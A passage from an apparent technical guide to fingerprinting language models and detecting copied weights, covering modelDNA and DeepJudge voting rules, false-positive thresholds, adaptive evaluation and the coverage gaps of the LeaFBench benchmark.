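Ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves all four signals high, and independent training leaves them low. If somebody has rearranged the weights, direct comparisons should show little similarity while the singular values still match. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore treat "low direct similarity, high invariant similarity" as informative in itself. This is sensible because three low signals could outweigh a high one in the formula and make a disguised copy look independent.

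modelDNA's singular values may be a weaker safeguard than this suggests. The tool calculates them from single matrices, and in its quick mode from a band of only 192 rows, so reordering the rows changes which ones it reads. An owner who adopts the policy should use products of matrices instead, which held up better in the GhostSpec trials. Since the modelDNA benchmark contains no disguised models, the owner also needs to measure how often innocent models show the same disagreement.

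Disagreement can have an ordinary cause. modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merged model by finding the shares, adding up to one, that best reproduce its sampled weights:

merged sample ≈ share₁ × parent₁ + share₂ × parent₂ + …

For NeuralPipe-7B, a merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares for the attention weights followed the published curve across the layers with a correlation of 0.999. A separate estimate from the normalisation scales disagreed, because the recipe mixed those scales half and half in every layer but varied the shares of the other weights from layer to layer. The disagreement came from how the model was made, not from any attempt to hide its origins.

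A test also needs a rule for signals it can't calculate. modelDNA replaces them with the average for unrelated pairs, so that a missing signal never counts as evidence of copying. But an adversary who makes a signal impossible to calculate then gains as much as one who defeats it. SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers, gets the verdict "no match", with a note that the layer counts differ. Anyone who overlooks the note could mistake the verdict for proof of independence.

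### Choose a voting rule

DeepJudge's majority rule has the same weakness as the formula. The following hypothetical uses invented error rates, with each of the six metrics wrongly flagging 1% of independent models. There are three copies:

- Copy A has rearranged neurons, which defeat all four white-box metrics. It answers exactly like the original, so both black-box metrics are zero.
- Copy B learned the right answers to exposed black-box cases. It defeats the two black-box metrics but none of the white-box ones.
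- Copy C combines both evasions.

Suppose the owner adds a seventh metric that compares weights in a way that rearranging can't affect. The owner then has three kinds of evidence: answers, neurons compared by position, and this new comparison. For the rule in the last row, the owner sets the thresholds so that each *kind* of evidence wrongly flags 1% of independent models.

| A model counts as a copy if flagged by | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C | False positives if errors are unrelated | False positives at worst |
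|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of six metrics | Cleared (2 votes) | Caught (4 votes) | Cleared (0 votes) | Almost none | 1.5% |
| Any of six metrics | Caught | Caught | Cleared | 5.9% | 6% |
| Any of six, each with an error rate of 1% ÷ 6 | Caught | Caught | Cleared | 1% | 1% |
| Any of seven, each with an error rate of 1% ÷ 7 | Caught | Caught | Caught | 1% | 1% |
| At least two of three kinds of evidence | Caught | Caught | Cleared (1 kind) | 0.03% | 1.5% |

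The 6% is the sum of six 1% error rates, and the total is that high only if no two metrics ever flag the same innocent model. Dividing the permitted error by the number of metrics keeps the total at or below 1% however the errors overlap. The table is based on the assumption that the stricter threshold misses no additional copies, because a copy scores well below it on any metric the copier hasn't defeated.

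With the seventh metric, the corrected threshold catches all three copies, but a single metric can decide the verdict, so one wrong assumption about that metric is enough to condemn an innocent developer. Requiring two kinds of evidence protects against this but misses copy C. The owner can partly make up for this by reporting copy C as unresolved and investigating why only one kind of evidence points to copying. The owner could reasonably use the corrected threshold to decide which models to investigate, and require two kinds of evidence before making a public accusation.

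The rule depends on the right kinds of evidence. With only DeepJudge's original six metrics, requiring evidence from both answers and neurons would miss all three copies, which is worse than the majority rule. The kinds of evidence also need different causes of false positives. For example, two models with a shared ancestor look related whether or not the comparison takes neuron position into account.

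### Recompute the thresholds

A threshold is valid for one version of a test and one population of independent models. Changing how DeepJudge generates its images, for example, requires a new threshold. The population also changes. If more developers train on other models' text, new independent models may resemble the owner's model more than older ones did, and an old threshold would flag too many of them as copies.

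The owner also needs enough independent models to use as controls. If a test flags none of n unrelated controls, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is about 12% for the 24 models used to set DeepJudge's CIFAR-10 thresholds. For modelDNA's 107 pairs it is nearly 3%, and probably higher because the same models appear in many pairs. To show directly that a metric's error rate is below one-sixth of 1%, as the corrected rule requires, an owner would need about 1,800 controls. Most owners would instead have to assume a shape for the distribution of scores, and that assumption is least reliable for the rare scores that matter. Tests that get exact p-values from the owner's random choices avoid this problem.

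Some of this work can be automated. Every change to the modelDNA code triggers a test on a set of artificial models. The tool must catch at least 95% of derivatives with at most 1% false positives, and none among independent models with the same architecture. Bin Adil and Aamir call these checks "a floor, not a claim". An owner could add every earlier evasion to such a set, so that the checks would catch a new version that brings back an old weakness.

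### Attack the new version before relying on it

In an adaptive evaluation, someone who has read the method tries to defeat it specifically. This should happen after the designers have finalized the test, and preferably be done by people who didn't design it. Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint with reworded questions and noisy outputs and described these as adaptive attacks, but both are general-purpose disturbances that require no knowledge of ZeroPrint.

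An operator with such knowledge might look for patterns in the questions. ZeroPrint and SetPrint both send ten or twenty close variants of each of a few questions. The operator could recognise the near-duplicates and return one stored answer to all of them, leaving no shift to measure. Han and colleagues report no trials of deliberate evasion, so SetPrint's results show only how well it works when nobody is trying to defeat it.

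The evaluation should report both evasion and the utility lost. In the DeepJudge trials, two copies evaded both black-box metrics, but one lost about three points of accuracy and the other about ten. The evaluation should give the highest evasion rate an attacker can reach at several levels of utility loss, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, and the added cost of running the model. The survey by Shao, Li and colleagues found no attack that was both fast and highly effective, and a slow service also loses customers.

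The evaluators should then measure false positives on whole model families that were not used to design the test or set its thresholds. If one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 is used to set the threshold and another serves as an "unseen" control, the second gives little evidence of how often the test will wrongly flag a model from a new company.

### What LeaFBench covers

A shared benchmark allows a fair comparison of tests. LeaFBench, which Shao and colleagues introduced with their survey, has 149 model instances from seven families, with between 1.1 and 14 billion weights. A test compares each instance with 13 possible source models, which makes 1,937 pairs. These are some of the published results:

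| Test | What it compares | AUC | Copies caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 99% |
| HuREF | Products of weights | 0.994 | 94% |
| REEF | Internal values | 0.896 | 63% |
| SetPrint | Shifts in answers | 0.776 | 40% |
| ZeroPrint | Shifts in answers | 0.720 | 37% |
| TRAP | Answers to odd prompts | 0.712 | 23% |
| MET | Distribution of answers | 0.654 | 36% |

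The last column matters more for accusations. TRAP has a higher AUC than MET but catches far fewer copies when false positives have to be rare. The number of questions also matters. ZeroPrint's AUC rose to 0.778 with 600 answers per model instead of 200, about the same AUC that SetPrint achieved with 200.

LeaFBench covers most of what ordinary developers do to a model: instruction training, full and LoRA fine-tuning, quantisation, merging, changing the system prompt or sampling settings, and having the model look up documents before answering. Only 14 of its 149 instances involve deliberate interference. In seven, a small model rewords the question, and in the other seven, the operator adds random noise to the scores from which the model picks its next token.

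The benchmark does not include models with reordered, rotated or rescaled weights, dummy neurons or pruning. It also leaves out targeted erasure of fingerprints, filters that refuse strange questions, rewritten answers, and services that combine several models. These omissions help to explain HuREF's excellent result, since Zhu and colleagues had already defeated HuREF by rotating the weights.

A test passes on LeaFBench's seven "distillation" models by finding the base model, even if it can't detect the teacher. For example, LeaFBench lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as a derivative of its base model, Qwen2.5-14B, and not of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1. These models therefore don't show whether a test can detect distillation in the sense used here.

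LeaFBench is also less varied than its 149 instances suggest. Of these, 84 differ from one of seven chat models only in the prompt, settings or surrounding software, so the benchmark contains only 65 different models for a test that reads weights. About 1,660 of the 1,937 pairs combine models from different families, but there are only seven families, which can be paired in 21 ways. A 1% false-positive rate on LeaFBench may therefore not hold for models from an eighth family.

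Some of the gaps would be quick to fill. An owner could add a disguised version of each of the 65 models in an afternoon by reordering neurons. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses much the same design for models that handle more than text. It has 154 instances and includes pruning.

### Choosing a test

If the weights are available, the tester should use them, because even the best answers-only test in the table above misses 60% of copies when hardly anyone is trying to evade it. Beyond that, the choice of test depends on how the tester thinks the model was copied.

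| Tester can see | Suspected route | Suitable tests | Known evasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tuning without disguise | Permutation test | Reordering neurons |
| Weights | Disguised weights | Matching test; products of weights that include the normalisation scales | Distillation into new weights |
| Weights | Merging | Matching test for shared ancestry; modelDNA's estimate of the recipe | Using a parent that the tester hasn't listed; changing the number of layers |
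| Weights | Distillation | Comparison with an earlier version of the suspect | Unusual answer formats; later fine-tuning on other text |
| Labels or probabilities from a classifier | Fine-tuning or extraction | DeepJudge's black-box metrics; images the owner's model gets wrong | Training on exposed cases; adversarial training |
| Text answers | Stolen weights | Watermarks or patterns spread over many answers; SetPrint if the owner added none | Learning and suppressing the pattern; sending test questions to another model |
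| Text answers | Distillation | WM-Basin if the owner watermarked the teacher; otherwise SCOUT | Later fine-tuning on other text; mixing several teachers |
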